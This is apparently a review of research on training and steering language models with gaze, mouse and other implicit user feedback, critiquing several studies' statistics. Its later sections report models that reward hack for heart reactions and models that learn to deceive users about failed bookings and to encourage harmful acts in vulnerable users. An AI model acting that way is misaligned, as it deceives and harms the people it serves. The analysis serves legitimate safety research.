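| Training | Grammatical sentences recognised | Ungrammatical sentences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, text only | 69% | 82% |
| DPO and cosine, no gaze | 78% | 72% |
| DPO and gaze, all features | 90% | 57% |

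The model trained with gaze missed more errors than the model trained on text alone. It was more accurate overall because it labeled more sentences grammatical, and most of the test sentences were. The average of the recognition rates for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fell slightly, from about 75% to 74%, so these results are no evidence that gaze made the model better at telling the two apart.

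Bondar and colleagues used Eyettention to simulate scanpaths for 30 additional sentence pairs. They could use only counts, since Eyettention does not predict durations. The results were almost the same as without the additional pairs and as with the cosine alone. They attribute this to the small number of synthetic pairs, the use of one gaze list per sentence and the lack of durations. They suggest using word-level features in future, which could show the model where in the sentence the error is.

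### Weighting tokens by what programmers look at

In *EyeMulator*, each token gets its own weight during fine-tuning. The weights come from EyeTrans, a set of recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java code. The researchers matched fixations to tokens and sorted the tokens into classes such as loops and variable declarations. If a class has n tokens and programmers fixated c of them, the estimated probability of a look is

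$$\theta = \frac{c+1}{n+2} .$$

For loops, θ is 0.62. The weight of a token is then

$$w = 1 + \frac{1}{\log(f+2)} + \theta,$$

where f is how often the token occurs, so rare tokens count for more. With natural logarithms, the weights for three invented tokens would be as follows.

| Token | Occurrences | Rarity term | Gaze term | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a loop | 98 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.84 |
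| In a class that programmers rarely look at | 98 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| In a loop | 1 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 2.53 |

Fine-tuning minimises the usual prediction loss with each token's part multiplied by its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_j w_j \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}) .$$

A poor prediction of the common loop token adds 30% more to the loss than an equally poor prediction of the common token in the neglected class. In this example, though, rarity affects the loss more than gaze does.

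A token's gaze value depends only on its class, so nobody had to read the training code. All loop tokens have the same value, whether or not the loop is correct. As with synthetic gaze, the weights therefore don't reflect anyone's reaction to a particular piece of code.

A second loss term, with a weight of 0.1, imitates DPO within a single program. The software simulates a scanpath through the code from sequences common in the recordings, such as a jump from a function declaration to a variable declaration. Tokens on the path count as chosen and the others as rejected. In ordinary DPO the rejected response is worse than the chosen one, but here both sets of tokens come from the same correct program. The code still needs the brackets that programmers skip in order to run, so making them less probable could do harm.

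The researchers tested six models with one to three billion parameters on completing Java code, translating it to C# and summarising it in English. They trained each model once on 200 examples and once on the full training data. The reported scores were higher with gaze weights in all 36 comparisons, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the gains.

The researchers tried several training recipes and reported the best run that passed their quality checks, which exaggerates the benefit of gaze data unless the baselines had just as many attempts. For translation with Llama 3.2 on the full data, the reported 60.53% matches the score of a version that used only the reading sessions, while the version with all the gaze data scored 59.33%.

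Completion and translation are also scored leniently. An output counts as an "exact match" if it contains the correct code or is contained in it, so a short correct fragment can get full credit. Several completion scores rose from 74–82% to over 99%, and a change in output length could have contributed.

The most informative comparison replaced the weights with random ones. For completion with Llama 3.2 on the full data, the results were:

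| Weights | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.94 |
| Random | 84.37 |
| Without the gaze term | 83.69 |
| Without rarity and gaze order | 83.99 |
| Full method | 85.13 |

Random weights achieved 76% of the gain. The remaining difference of 0.76 points is about ten of the 1,318 test examples. Both partial versions scored below random weights, which suggests that chance can produce differences of this size.

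With two other models, random weights scored much lower than the full method, for example 52.44% against 65.66% for translation with DeepSeek-Coder. But the full method's scores in these comparisons match an older set of experiments in the paper and differ from its current main results, so the two methods may not have had the same set-up.

The researchers also measured whether the fine-tuned Llama model distributed its attention over the input differently. For completion, the entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention is spread more widely, went from 8.62056 to 8.62055. If the weights help, they probably do so by changing which tokens the model learns to predict well, since its attention to the code hardly changed.

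### Steering the choice of words with a gaze predictor

Gaze can also guide a finished model. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, a language model proposes continuations and a gaze predictor helps to choose among them. The score of a text y for prompt x is

$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{w \in y} G(w),$$

where G(w) is the predicted first-pass reading time of word w, in standard deviations from the mean. First-pass reading time is the time a reader spends on a word before the eyes leave it for the first time. In the invented record from earlier, Ana's first-pass time on "borrows" is 260 milliseconds, although her total reading time is 470.

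The gaze weight λ determines the direction. A negative value favours words that people read quickly, a positive value favours words that slow them down, and zero switches the gaze predictor off. Suppose the model is completing "The sky is":

| Word | Log-probability | Predicted time | Score, λ = −2 | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
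| cerulean | −1.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

"Blue" scores highest when λ is −2 or 0, and "cerulean" scores highest when λ is 2. The program uses beam search to keep the eight best partial texts at each step, so it can still drop a word if its predicted time changes when its last token is added.

The researchers built the gaze predictor by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on the *EMTeC* recordings. The predictor could use only the preceding text, because later text doesn't exist yet during generation. This is one reason they chose first-pass reading time, which excludes later returns to a word. On held-out texts, the predictor explained 35.5% of the variance in reading times, compared with 31.4% for a linear regression on word length and frequency.

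The scoring rule is closely related to RLHF. The formula behind DPO, which expresses the reward through the best policy, can be rearranged to

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x) .$$

If the reward r is the total predicted reading time and β is 1/λ, the right-hand side equals S(y) minus a term that is the same for every response. For a positive λ, gaze-guided decoding therefore searches for the text to which an ideal RLHF policy would assign the highest probability if developers rewarded it for long reading times. A negative λ corresponds to a reward for short reading times. When λ is 2, β, which weights the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.5.

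A gaze weight (λ) that is too large causes the kind of problem the drift penalty is meant to prevent. When λ was below −3 or above 3, the outputs sometimes became highly repetitive. One story generated with λ at 5 joined more than a dozen words with hyphens, presumably because such a string has a very long predicted reading time.

### A test with real readers

A three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short stories for six prompts, with the gaze weight λ set to −2, 0 and 2. Without the gaze predictor, one story opened with "Emily had always been the bridesmaid, never the bride." The easier version said that Emma "had come in second place", while the harder one called her "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up". In general, a higher λ produced fewer words and shorter sentences, but the words were longer and rarer.

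Twelve native speakers of English and twelve advanced learners read six stories each, two for every gaze weight, while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. First-pass reading times changed in the intended direction in both groups, and more strongly among the learners. Readers also rated the stories as more difficult when the gaze weight was higher. Slowing readers down was easier than speeding them up, which makes sense because every word takes some minimum time to read.

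But for native speakers, word length and prevalence (the share of native speakers who know a word) explained the entire effect on reading times. For the learners, they explained all of it except some of the slowing at λ = 2. The researchers suggest the learners met many words they did not know, which prevalence among native speakers would not fully capture. A program that simply favoured short, well-known words would presumably have had much the same effect on native speakers.

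The effect is narrow partly because of the choice of measure. First-pass reading time mostly reflects the difficulty of single words, whereas rereading is more closely related to sentence structure. The researchers tried go-past time, which includes some rereading, but their predictor was much less accurate on it.

### Reading behaviour and preference as targets

A language model can be trained to predict how people read, to write text that people read in a certain way, or to write text that people prefer. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) pursued the first aim. They fine-tuned a language model on psychometric data, which measure how people process language, to make it a better model of that processing. Such a model could predict exactly where readers will stumble without writing any better.

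Gaze-guided decoding aims to produce a certain reading behaviour, and an eye tracker can measure whether it does, without asking for anyone's opinion. But someone has to decide whether the reading should be fast or slow. A language teacher may want a text that is hard enough to learn from, while a public office may want the easiest possible wording. A preference label already reflects the reader's own decision for the labelled text.

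In the story experiment, the gaze weight changed how difficult readers found the stories but hardly changed how interesting they found them, so reading ease can change without much change in liking. In OASST-ETC, readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, so reading ease and liking are probably slightly related in answers to questions.

They can also conflict. Suppose a model is explaining why the sky is blue and considers a false answer in short, familiar words and a correct one that mentions scattering and wavelengths:

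| Answer | Log-probability | Total predicted time | Score, λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects the sea | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Air scatters short wavelengths more | −3.0 | 0.5 | −4.0 |

The model would choose the correct answer on its own, but adding the gaze predictor makes it choose the false one because people would read that one faster. An annotator who knows the physics would prefer the correct answer even though it takes longer to read.

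## Mouse movement and webcam gaze from ordinary users

Most computer users already have a webcam and a mouse, which can record individual readers without a laboratory. Chang and colleagues used them to build IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), a dataset of people questioning language models and judging the answers. They then tested whether the recordings predict people's choices, and whether the predictions make good training labels.

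### Conversations with one or two models

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles that most people would recognize but not know well. After calibrating the webcam, they asked at least three questions about each topic and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation.

In the pairwise setting, two models answered side by side and the worker marked the better answer. In the pointwise setting, one model answered, and the worker rated each answer and compared it with the previous one. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. About ten times a second, the website recorded the positions of the worker's gaze and mouse, along with the character of text at each position.

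The researchers admitted only experienced workers with good records who scored at least 70% in the calibration test. They then checked for workers who rarely looked at the responses or got through little of the text, and read the summary each worker wrote after a conversation. They removed 24 of the 83 workers. These 24 had done 9.4% of the tasks.

That leaves 59 workers, the number in the abstract. But the paper attributes the same 1,336 tasks to both the 83 workers and the remaining 59. If 1,336 is the count before the exclusions, about 1,210 tasks remain. If it is the count afterwards, the workers originally did about 1,475. The reward models used all 695 pairwise examples in the 1,336, so either that total already leaves out the removed workers or the researchers trained on those workers' data too.

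IFLLM's 1,336 examples are also probably single questions from at most about 445 conversations, rather than separate conversations. The paper calls the 695 pairwise examples "tasks" in one place and "queries" in another, but the number of pointwise comparisons fits single questions better. Workers preferred the current answer to the previous one in 70% of comparisons, and the researchers balanced the data by discarding some of these, which left 248 examples. Balancing keeps 60% of the comparisons, so there were originally about 413. The 641 pointwise "tasks" would yield 427 comparisons if they are single questions in conversations of three, but at least 1,282 if they are whole conversations.

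Twenty-seven workers did 80% of the tasks. They were ordinary users in that they used their own computers, but they were also experienced, paid annotators.

### How precisely a webcam locates the eyes

The website estimated gaze with WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser. Papoutsaki et al. (2016) introduced this tracker in *WebGazer*. It learns from what users do on the page, assuming that they look at what they click. Each click therefore pairs a camera image of the eyes with a position on the page, and a regression uses these pairs to estimate where the user is looking in new images.

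Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, measured an average error of 4.51 centimetres for WebGazer among 101 people at home. Their company sells a competing tracker, which did better (2.18 centimetres), but other researchers have found similar errors for WebGazer. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a median error of 3.72 degrees in a national sample, or 3.9 centimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres, compared with 0.76 degrees in the laboratory. *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (2023) cites an average error of 4.17 degrees and therefore analyses regions of the screen instead of single fixations.

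An error of four centimetres spans several words across and several lines down. Chang and colleagues reduced the problem with a large font and wide line spacing, but someone reading "sea" in the sentence about the sky could still appear to be reading another sentence. Vertical gaze position is harder to measure than horizontal. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), a collection of webcam recordings of reading, describes an earlier test in which a webcam distinguished left from right more clearly than up from down.

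Webcam gaze is much better suited to showing which of two side-by-side responses someone is reading, because the centres of the two text boxes are roughly 15 centimetres apart on a laptop screen 30 centimetres wide.

Errors also grow as people move. In Belopolsky and Perdreau's test of their own tracker, three minutes of a game that encouraged head movement added 0.59 centimetres to the error. IFLLM workers who chose several topics did not recalibrate between conversations, so later conversations may have larger errors.

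### When the mouse follows the eyes

Researchers have long used mouse movement as a substitute for eye tracking. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva, 2025) describes it as a fairly reasonable substitute on search results pages, where people often point at what they are considering. People have less reason to move the mouse when they are reading a paragraph.

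In IFLLM, mouse and gaze positions correlated weakly when workers read short responses, but strongly when they read medium and long ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this to scrolling, because long responses did not fit in the text box and workers had to place the mouse over the box to scroll.

Two other features of the study probably strengthened the correlation. The instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to the places they looked at, which people don't normally do. WebGazer can also keep recalibrating from clicks and mouse movements, and if the researchers left this function on, the gaze estimates depended partly on the same mouse data they were compared with.

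Workers focused mostly on the early part of a response. They read short responses quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones. They also read the left response faster than the right one.

Layout affected which words they appeared to look at. Gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but around the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand one. Tracker error could account for part of this difference. Regressions like WebGazer's tend to pull uncertain estimates towards the average position, which is probably near the middle of the screen. The opening words on the right and the line endings on the left are both close to the middle.

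### Predicting the choice from behaviour

The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict which response a worker preferred. Its inputs were the lengths of the question and the responses, plus measures of gaze and mouse movement. They compared it with ModernBERT, a small language model they trained on the text, and with two large models that judged the responses without further training. The table shows how often each method matched the worker's choice, in percent.

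| Method | Pairwise, 695 examples | Pointwise, 248 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text only | 53.0 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B, text only | 55.0 | Not tested |
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| ModernBERT, text and behaviour | 59.0 | 53.2 |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7 | Not reported |
| Random forest, best 50 features | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| The same without gaze | 62.7 | 60.9 |
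| The same without the mouse | 60.9 | 60.1 |

Behaviour clearly helps, but the 64.2% figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best 50 features by training a random forest on all the data, including the examples they later used for testing. Features that happened to match the choices in those examples were therefore more likely to be kept. The forest with all features avoids this problem and beats text alone by 5.2 points instead of 8.7.

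A second kind of leakage is possible if the 695 examples are single questions. Within a conversation, the worker and the two models stay the same, so someone who preferred the left-hand model twice will probably prefer it again. The researchers split the data into five parts for testing but don't mention keeping each conversation in one part.

The separate contributions of gaze and mouse are harder to establish. Removing gaze lowers the score by 1.5 points, or about ten of the 695 examples, and removing the mouse lowers it by 3.3 points, or about 23. If two versions of the forest differ on 20% of the examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 points. On that assumption, the drop from removing gaze could be due to chance.

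The text-only baseline is also weak. ModernBERT trained on only about 556 pairs in each round, and the researchers didn't test a reward model trained on a large preference dataset. On other data, the established reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* matched people's choices in 60% to 66% of pairs. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did poorly, which suggests these choices are unusually hard to predict from text. All the answers came from capable models, and workers knew too little about the topics to notice subtle errors.

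Behaviour was far less useful for predicting how workers rated a single response, explaining only about 5% of the variation in ratings from 1 to 5. This is likely in part because workers rarely changed their rating within a conversation. A user's behaviour may show which of two answers they prefer without showing whether they like either one.

### From ten positions a second to a few totals

Most of the features are totals or averages for a whole response. Suppose someone compares two answers about the colour of the sky and spends 44 seconds reading them. The website records about 440 gaze positions and 440 mouse positions, which the researchers would reduce to values such as these:

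| Gaze feature | Left response | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the response | 18 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Furthest character reached | 220 | 500 |
| Share of the response covered | 55% | 100% |
| Left time minus right time | −8 seconds | |
| Left time divided by right time | 0.69 | |

The mouse features are almost the same. Before calculating times, the researchers filled short gaps by assuming that a person whose gaze landed on a response kept looking at it for another second.

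Time features were among the most important in the random forest, and people tended to spend longer on the response they preferred. They were also more likely to prefer the right-hand response the further they had read into it, although this effect levelled off at both ends of the range. Response length mattered less than these measures.

This result fits the laboratory finding that readers spend slightly less time per word on chosen responses, because people may read a good answer easily but also read more of it. The workers studied by de Langis and colleagues also skipped fewer words in the response they chose.

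Some of the predictive power may come from the act of choosing. The questions appeared below the responses, and one group of features covers the whole session, including the time workers spent answering. A worker who had decided on the left response may have rested the mouse there or checked it again. Users in a normal chat don't answer such questions, so this part of the signal would disappear. The researchers also calculated features that exclude the estimated answering periods, but the best 50 features include both kinds.

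The recordings contain information about order. The researchers divided each session into 20 equal periods and calculated the average reading position in each. Of all the features, these averages were the closest to a dense signal, but except for those at the beginning and end of the session, most did not rank among the best 50.

Totals suit such data because an error of several centimetres matters little when adding up the seconds spent on each side of the screen, but it can assign a fixation to the wrong sentence. Totals also give a random forest the same number of inputs for every pair, even though responses differ in length. The 695 choices are also too few to learn what a look at any particular word means.

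De Langis and colleagues obtained values for single words from mouse movements over blurred text. They added up the time spent on each word, ignoring visits shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds, and converted the totals to a scale from 0 for an unread word to 5 for one viewed for a very long time. This gives a dense signal without a camera, but it changes how people read. Of the 20 people who commented on the mouse tracking after a pilot study, seven disliked it because it slowed them down.

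Dense values still need interpreting. In one example, a person asked for ways to flavour beef patties, and a response claimed that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. An annotator spent a long time on this odd phrase but chose the response anyway. A training method that rewarded the words with the longest reading times would have favoured that phrase. Pairs of annotators who agreed on the better response also attended to only slightly more of the same words than pairs who disagreed (an overlap of 0.16 compared with 0.13).

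### Training on predicted choices

Chang and colleagues next used the predictions as training labels. They fine-tuned eight models with roughly one to four billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL and several versions of Qwen, on the responses in the dataset. They then trained each model with DPO, where the chosen response was the one the reward model predicted the worker would prefer. The predictions came from the test rounds, so no reward model labelled an example from its own training data.

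Because the predictions are often wrong, the researchers used rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels, to emphasise pairs on which the reward model was confident. They do not explain how they turned confidence into weights. They also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, because training without it often made both responses less probable.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then compared each model's answers to 300 questions before and after DPO, scoring both from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain over the fine-tuned model. Each gain has a reported standard error of about 0.05.

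| Source of the labels | Match with workers' choices (%) | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100 | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5 | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text and behaviour | 59.0 | 0.20 |
| Random forest without the mouse | 60.9 | 0.11 |
| Random forest without gaze | 62.7 | 0.35 |
| Random forest with both | 64.2 | 0.19 |

The largest gain came from mouse data without gaze. Longer answers do not explain this gain, because these models' average answer length fell from 228.6 before DPO to 202.5 after it.

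Adding gaze made the reward model slightly more accurate but cut the gain almost in half. Chang and colleagues suspect that the random forest fitted noise in the gaze data, which harmed the models' longer responses. The scores by response length are consistent with this. Adding gaze barely changed the gain for short responses (from 0.22 to 0.20), but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.13 for medium responses and from 0.43 to 0.23 for long ones.

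Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily produce better labels. If a worker chose the worse response out of personal taste or carelessness, predicting that choice correctly raises the random forest's accuracy, but training on the label teaches the language model to write worse answers. Gaze could improve such predictions without indicating which response is better. Because rDPO uses confidence, a few very confident wrong predictions could also do more harm than many uncertain ones.

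But the reversal may be due to chance. In the published scores, leaving out gaze helped five of the eight models and hurt three. The average difference is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.08 if each model counts as one observation. The study's main result, the advantage of mouse labels over text-only labels, appears in six of the eight models and averages 0.23, with a standard error of 0.12. With only eight models, neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

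Even this calculation leaves out some uncertainty. All eight models learned from the same few hundred labels, so a set that happened to be good would have helped all of them. The automatic scores for individual models also vary. The fine-tuned version of OLMo2 1B, which should have been the same in every comparison, scored from 4.23 to 4.62 depending on which DPO model GPT-4.1 mini compared it with.

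The workers' own choices came without a confidence value, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them and rDPO for all the predictions. Either the labels or the loss could have caused the difference in gain, so the low gain from the workers' choices does not show that behaviour makes better labels than explicit feedback. Applying ordinary DPO to the mouse-based predictions would separate the two. Another useful test would keep the workers' choices but estimate their confidence from their behaviour.

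The random forest needs a person's behaviour as input, so it cannot score a response that nobody has read. It can label old conversations for DPO, but ordinary RLHF would require people to read new responses throughout training, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The human check

A small test with people cost $270. Crowdworkers compared answers from Llama 3.2 3B before and after DPO for 30 questions, with two workers judging each comparison. They were instructed to use the internet to check one claim from each answer, to help them find errors.

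The test covered labels from text-only ModernBERT and from the random forest with both gaze and mouse data. It did not include the random forest without gaze, so no human judgements support the largest gain.

| Human judgement, after DPO minus before | Random forest with both | ModernBERT, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.18 | −0.15 |
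| Informativeness | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| Direct comparison | 0.33 | −0.41 |

People judged the model's answers to be better overall and more relevant after it was trained on the behaviour-based labels. No other differences were statistically significant. Both results come from about 60 judgements. On overall quality, 22 favoured the trained model, nine favoured the original and the rest were ties.

A summary table elsewhere in the appendix lists the text-only result for overall quality as −0.41, but the detailed table lists it as −0.05. The direct comparison also has a result of −0.41, so someone probably copied that number into the wrong column. The advantage in overall quality is therefore more likely to be 0.43 points than the 0.79 implied by the summary table.

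The human and automatic judgements also disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. On all 300 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's scores showed a larger gain from text-only labels (0.54) than from labels based on gaze and mouse movement (0.38). On the 30 questions in the human test, the automatic gain in the summary table is 0.47 for both. Chang and colleagues argue that the automatic scores are valid because GPT-4.1 mini agreed with workers about as well as workers agreed with one another. But the workers agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.35 for overall quality.

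### Copying, follow-up messages and edits

Companies that run chatbots can collect other kinds of implicit feedback without a camera. For example, a user who copies an answer probably found it useful. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied how to train a reward model on such actions.

The difficulty is that a missing copy can mean two things. The user may have disliked the answer, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but rarely copy a friendly reply in a casual conversation. If p is the probability that the user likes a response and q is the probability that a user would copy it if they liked it, then

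$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

| Type of response | p | q | Probability that an uncopied response was liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Casual reply | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.78 |

A user who doesn't copy a factual answer probably found it unsatisfactory, but not copying a casual reply is almost no evidence either way. The ImplicitRM method trains one estimator for p and another for q, and uses both to decide how far each uncopied response should count as disliked.

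Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are correct. These probabilities are hard to estimate because the logs record only copying, which happens with probability pq. A popular response that people seldom copy (p = 0.8, q = 0.1) and an unpopular one that the few people who like it usually copy (p = 0.1, q = 0.8) are both copied 8% of the time. Telling them apart requires a further assumption or other evidence.

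Wang and colleagues simulated copying in their experiments. They converted the explicit ratings in three datasets to liked or disliked, and generated copies only for liked responses. Real users may also copy a bad answer, for example to correct it or complain about it.

Follow-up messages can reveal more about what went wrong, as when a user replies that the explanation was too technical or asks for a source. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such reactions in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. It tested whether the content of the feedback is useful for training, beyond whether the feedback was positive or negative. The content helped on the short questions of MT-Bench, but not on the longer and more complex ones of WildBench.

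Edits are naturally dense, because each word in the response either stays or changes. Chang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gao and colleagues on learning users' preferences from their edits. If someone deletes the false clause about the sea and keeps the rest of the answer, the edit, unlike a long look, shows that the user objected to those words.

| Signal | Form in which researchers used it | Dense as used | Perception signal |
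|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and webcam gaze in IFLLM | Mostly totals for each response | Mostly not | Yes |
| Mouse over blurred text | Time on each word | Yes | Yes |
| Copying in ImplicitRM | Copied or not | No | No |
| Follow-up messages | Type of reaction to a response | No | No |
| Edits | Words kept or changed | Yes | No |

Better records could make copying and follow-up messages denser signals. A log could store which sentence a user copied, and a program could link a complaint to the passage it mentions. Either would locate the relevant text more precisely than a webcam with a four-centimetre error, though only for users who copy or complain.

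## Risks of rewarding attention and of recording readers

In IFLLM, people tended to spend longer on the response they preferred. A developer might therefore reward a policy for the time people spend reading its responses. The policy could then get more reward without writing anything people like better, by using rare words and tangled sentences, making startling claims, or writing more, since all three increase reading time.

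Rewarding reading time could strongly push a model toward text that takes longer to read. The best policy under RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the reward is the average reading time per fixated word, in units of 100 milliseconds, and β is 0.5. *EMTeC* readers averaged 404 milliseconds on poetry and 273 on fiction, so training would multiply the odds of a poem over a story by e^((4.04 − 2.73)/0.5), or about 14. If the original model answered half of all requests for "something to read" with a poem and half with a story, the trained model would write a poem 93% of the time.

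A reward for total reading time would favour longer responses. At the pace of the OASST-ETC readers, 100 extra words add about 27 seconds if people read them.

But training on reading behaviour does not always produce longer text. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, responses became shorter after DPO with mouse-based labels. The researchers used those labels only to choose between existing responses, and they ran the procedure once. The risk is greater if developers keep recording how users read the newest model's responses and training on the results. Chang and colleagues hope for such a cycle, in which better responses attract more users, whose behaviour then provides more training data.

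### Which training methods are exposed

The risk depends on whether longer looks can increase the reward for a whole response.

| Method | What the gaze or mouse data do | Can holding the reader's attention earn more? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reading time | Set the reward | Yes |
| DPO labels predicted from behaviour | Help decide which response counts as chosen | Yes, especially over repeated rounds |
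| Gaze-guided decoding with a positive weight | Raise the score of slow text | Yes, by design |
| GazeReward | Serve as one input to a model trained on choices | Only if the model has learned to favour such text |
| GazeDistrib | Divide a finished score among tokens | Not for the whole response |
| *EyeMulator*'s token weights | Weight tokens in existing code | No |

GazeReward is less likely to reward attention for its own sake, because human choices determine whether longer looks raise or lower the score. In OASST-ETC, people spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses, so a reward model might learn to favour text that is easier to read. A policy could still exploit errors in the gaze predictor, much as gaze-guided decoding produced long hyphenated strings. However, Galliamov and colleagues found no sign of serious exploitation when they trained policies with a gaze-fed reward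 model. A separate reward model scored those policies about the same as policies trained with ordinary PPO.

GazeDistrib can still favour individual words with long predicted reading times, as in the earlier example of "blue" and "cerulean".

### Evidence from hearts and thumbs

The best evidence on these risks comes from experiments that trained models on user reactions other than gaze. These experiments show what can go wrong with such rewards, but not how often it would happen if the reward were reading time.

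*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model for Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions. Users give a heart by holding down a response and selecting the symbol, which they do for about one response in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to return. For every ten-percentage-point increase in a new user's share of hearts on the first day, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who already like the chatbot both give hearts and come back.

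Researchers first trained a reward model on one million responses to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, using the same training weights for helpfulness and safety but different ones for hearts, and randomly assigned users to the versions. Each version answered at least one million prompts.

| Result | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
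|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in response length | Baseline | +1% | −2% |

Han and colleagues state in their introduction that the model gained hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which both scores fell. Helpfulness fell by 16%, but a reward model produced that score, so it is unclear how much worse the responses would seem to users.

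The smaller gain in hearts is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the same person may have written many of them, so the true interval is probably wider.

Responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user had not finished. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a side effect of how developers measure success. Both versions trained for hearts also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question.

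But goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. Even if each added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, hearts would increase by only about 2%. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and Han and colleagues attribute it mostly to a more cheerful tone.

A reward for reading time would probably have a different side effect, because a goodbye gives people little to read. But it might also give low scores to appropriate refusals, because they are usually short. The heart-based reward model sometimes did this because users rarely react warmly to refusals.

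### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied more harmful behaviour with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on positive and negative feedback from another language model that played the users. They repeated the training in rounds, each time collecting feedback on the updated model's responses. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

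Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when simulated users wanted support for it. In the booking conversations, the software reported an error that users could not see, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a harmful response earns an extra reward g from a vulnerable user but loses l with anyone else. If the model has to treat everyone alike, harmful responses pay only when

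$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g > 49\,l.$$

If the model can tell the groups apart, harmful responses to vulnerable users increase its reward whenever g is positive, however small the group. The model identified these users from descriptions of their character, and the effect persisted when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Common safeguards did not reliably solve the problem. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but had little effect on the harmful encouragement. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking.

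These results show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how common it would be among real users. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected problems, and they describe the set-up for risky decisions as unrealistic. However, they got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite earlier experiments in which recommender systems had an incentive to influence users in harmful ways to get better feedback.

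A chatbot that recorded its users' gaze might get more clues about whom to target, such as signs that someone struggles with the language. Paid annotation is safer in this respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on most annotators but cannot adapt them to one person.

Attention can also differ from satisfaction without any manipulation. In IFLLM, behaviour poorly predicted people's ratings of single responses. A user may read a confusing answer twice because they need the information, and if reading time were rewarded, the second reading would raise that answer's reward.

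### When behaviour is more reliable than a rating

Ratings also have faults, and reading behaviour can expose some of them, such as when a rater chooses a response without reading it. In quality checks for IFLLM, Chang and colleagues used gaze data to flag 39 workers and removed 24 after a closer look.

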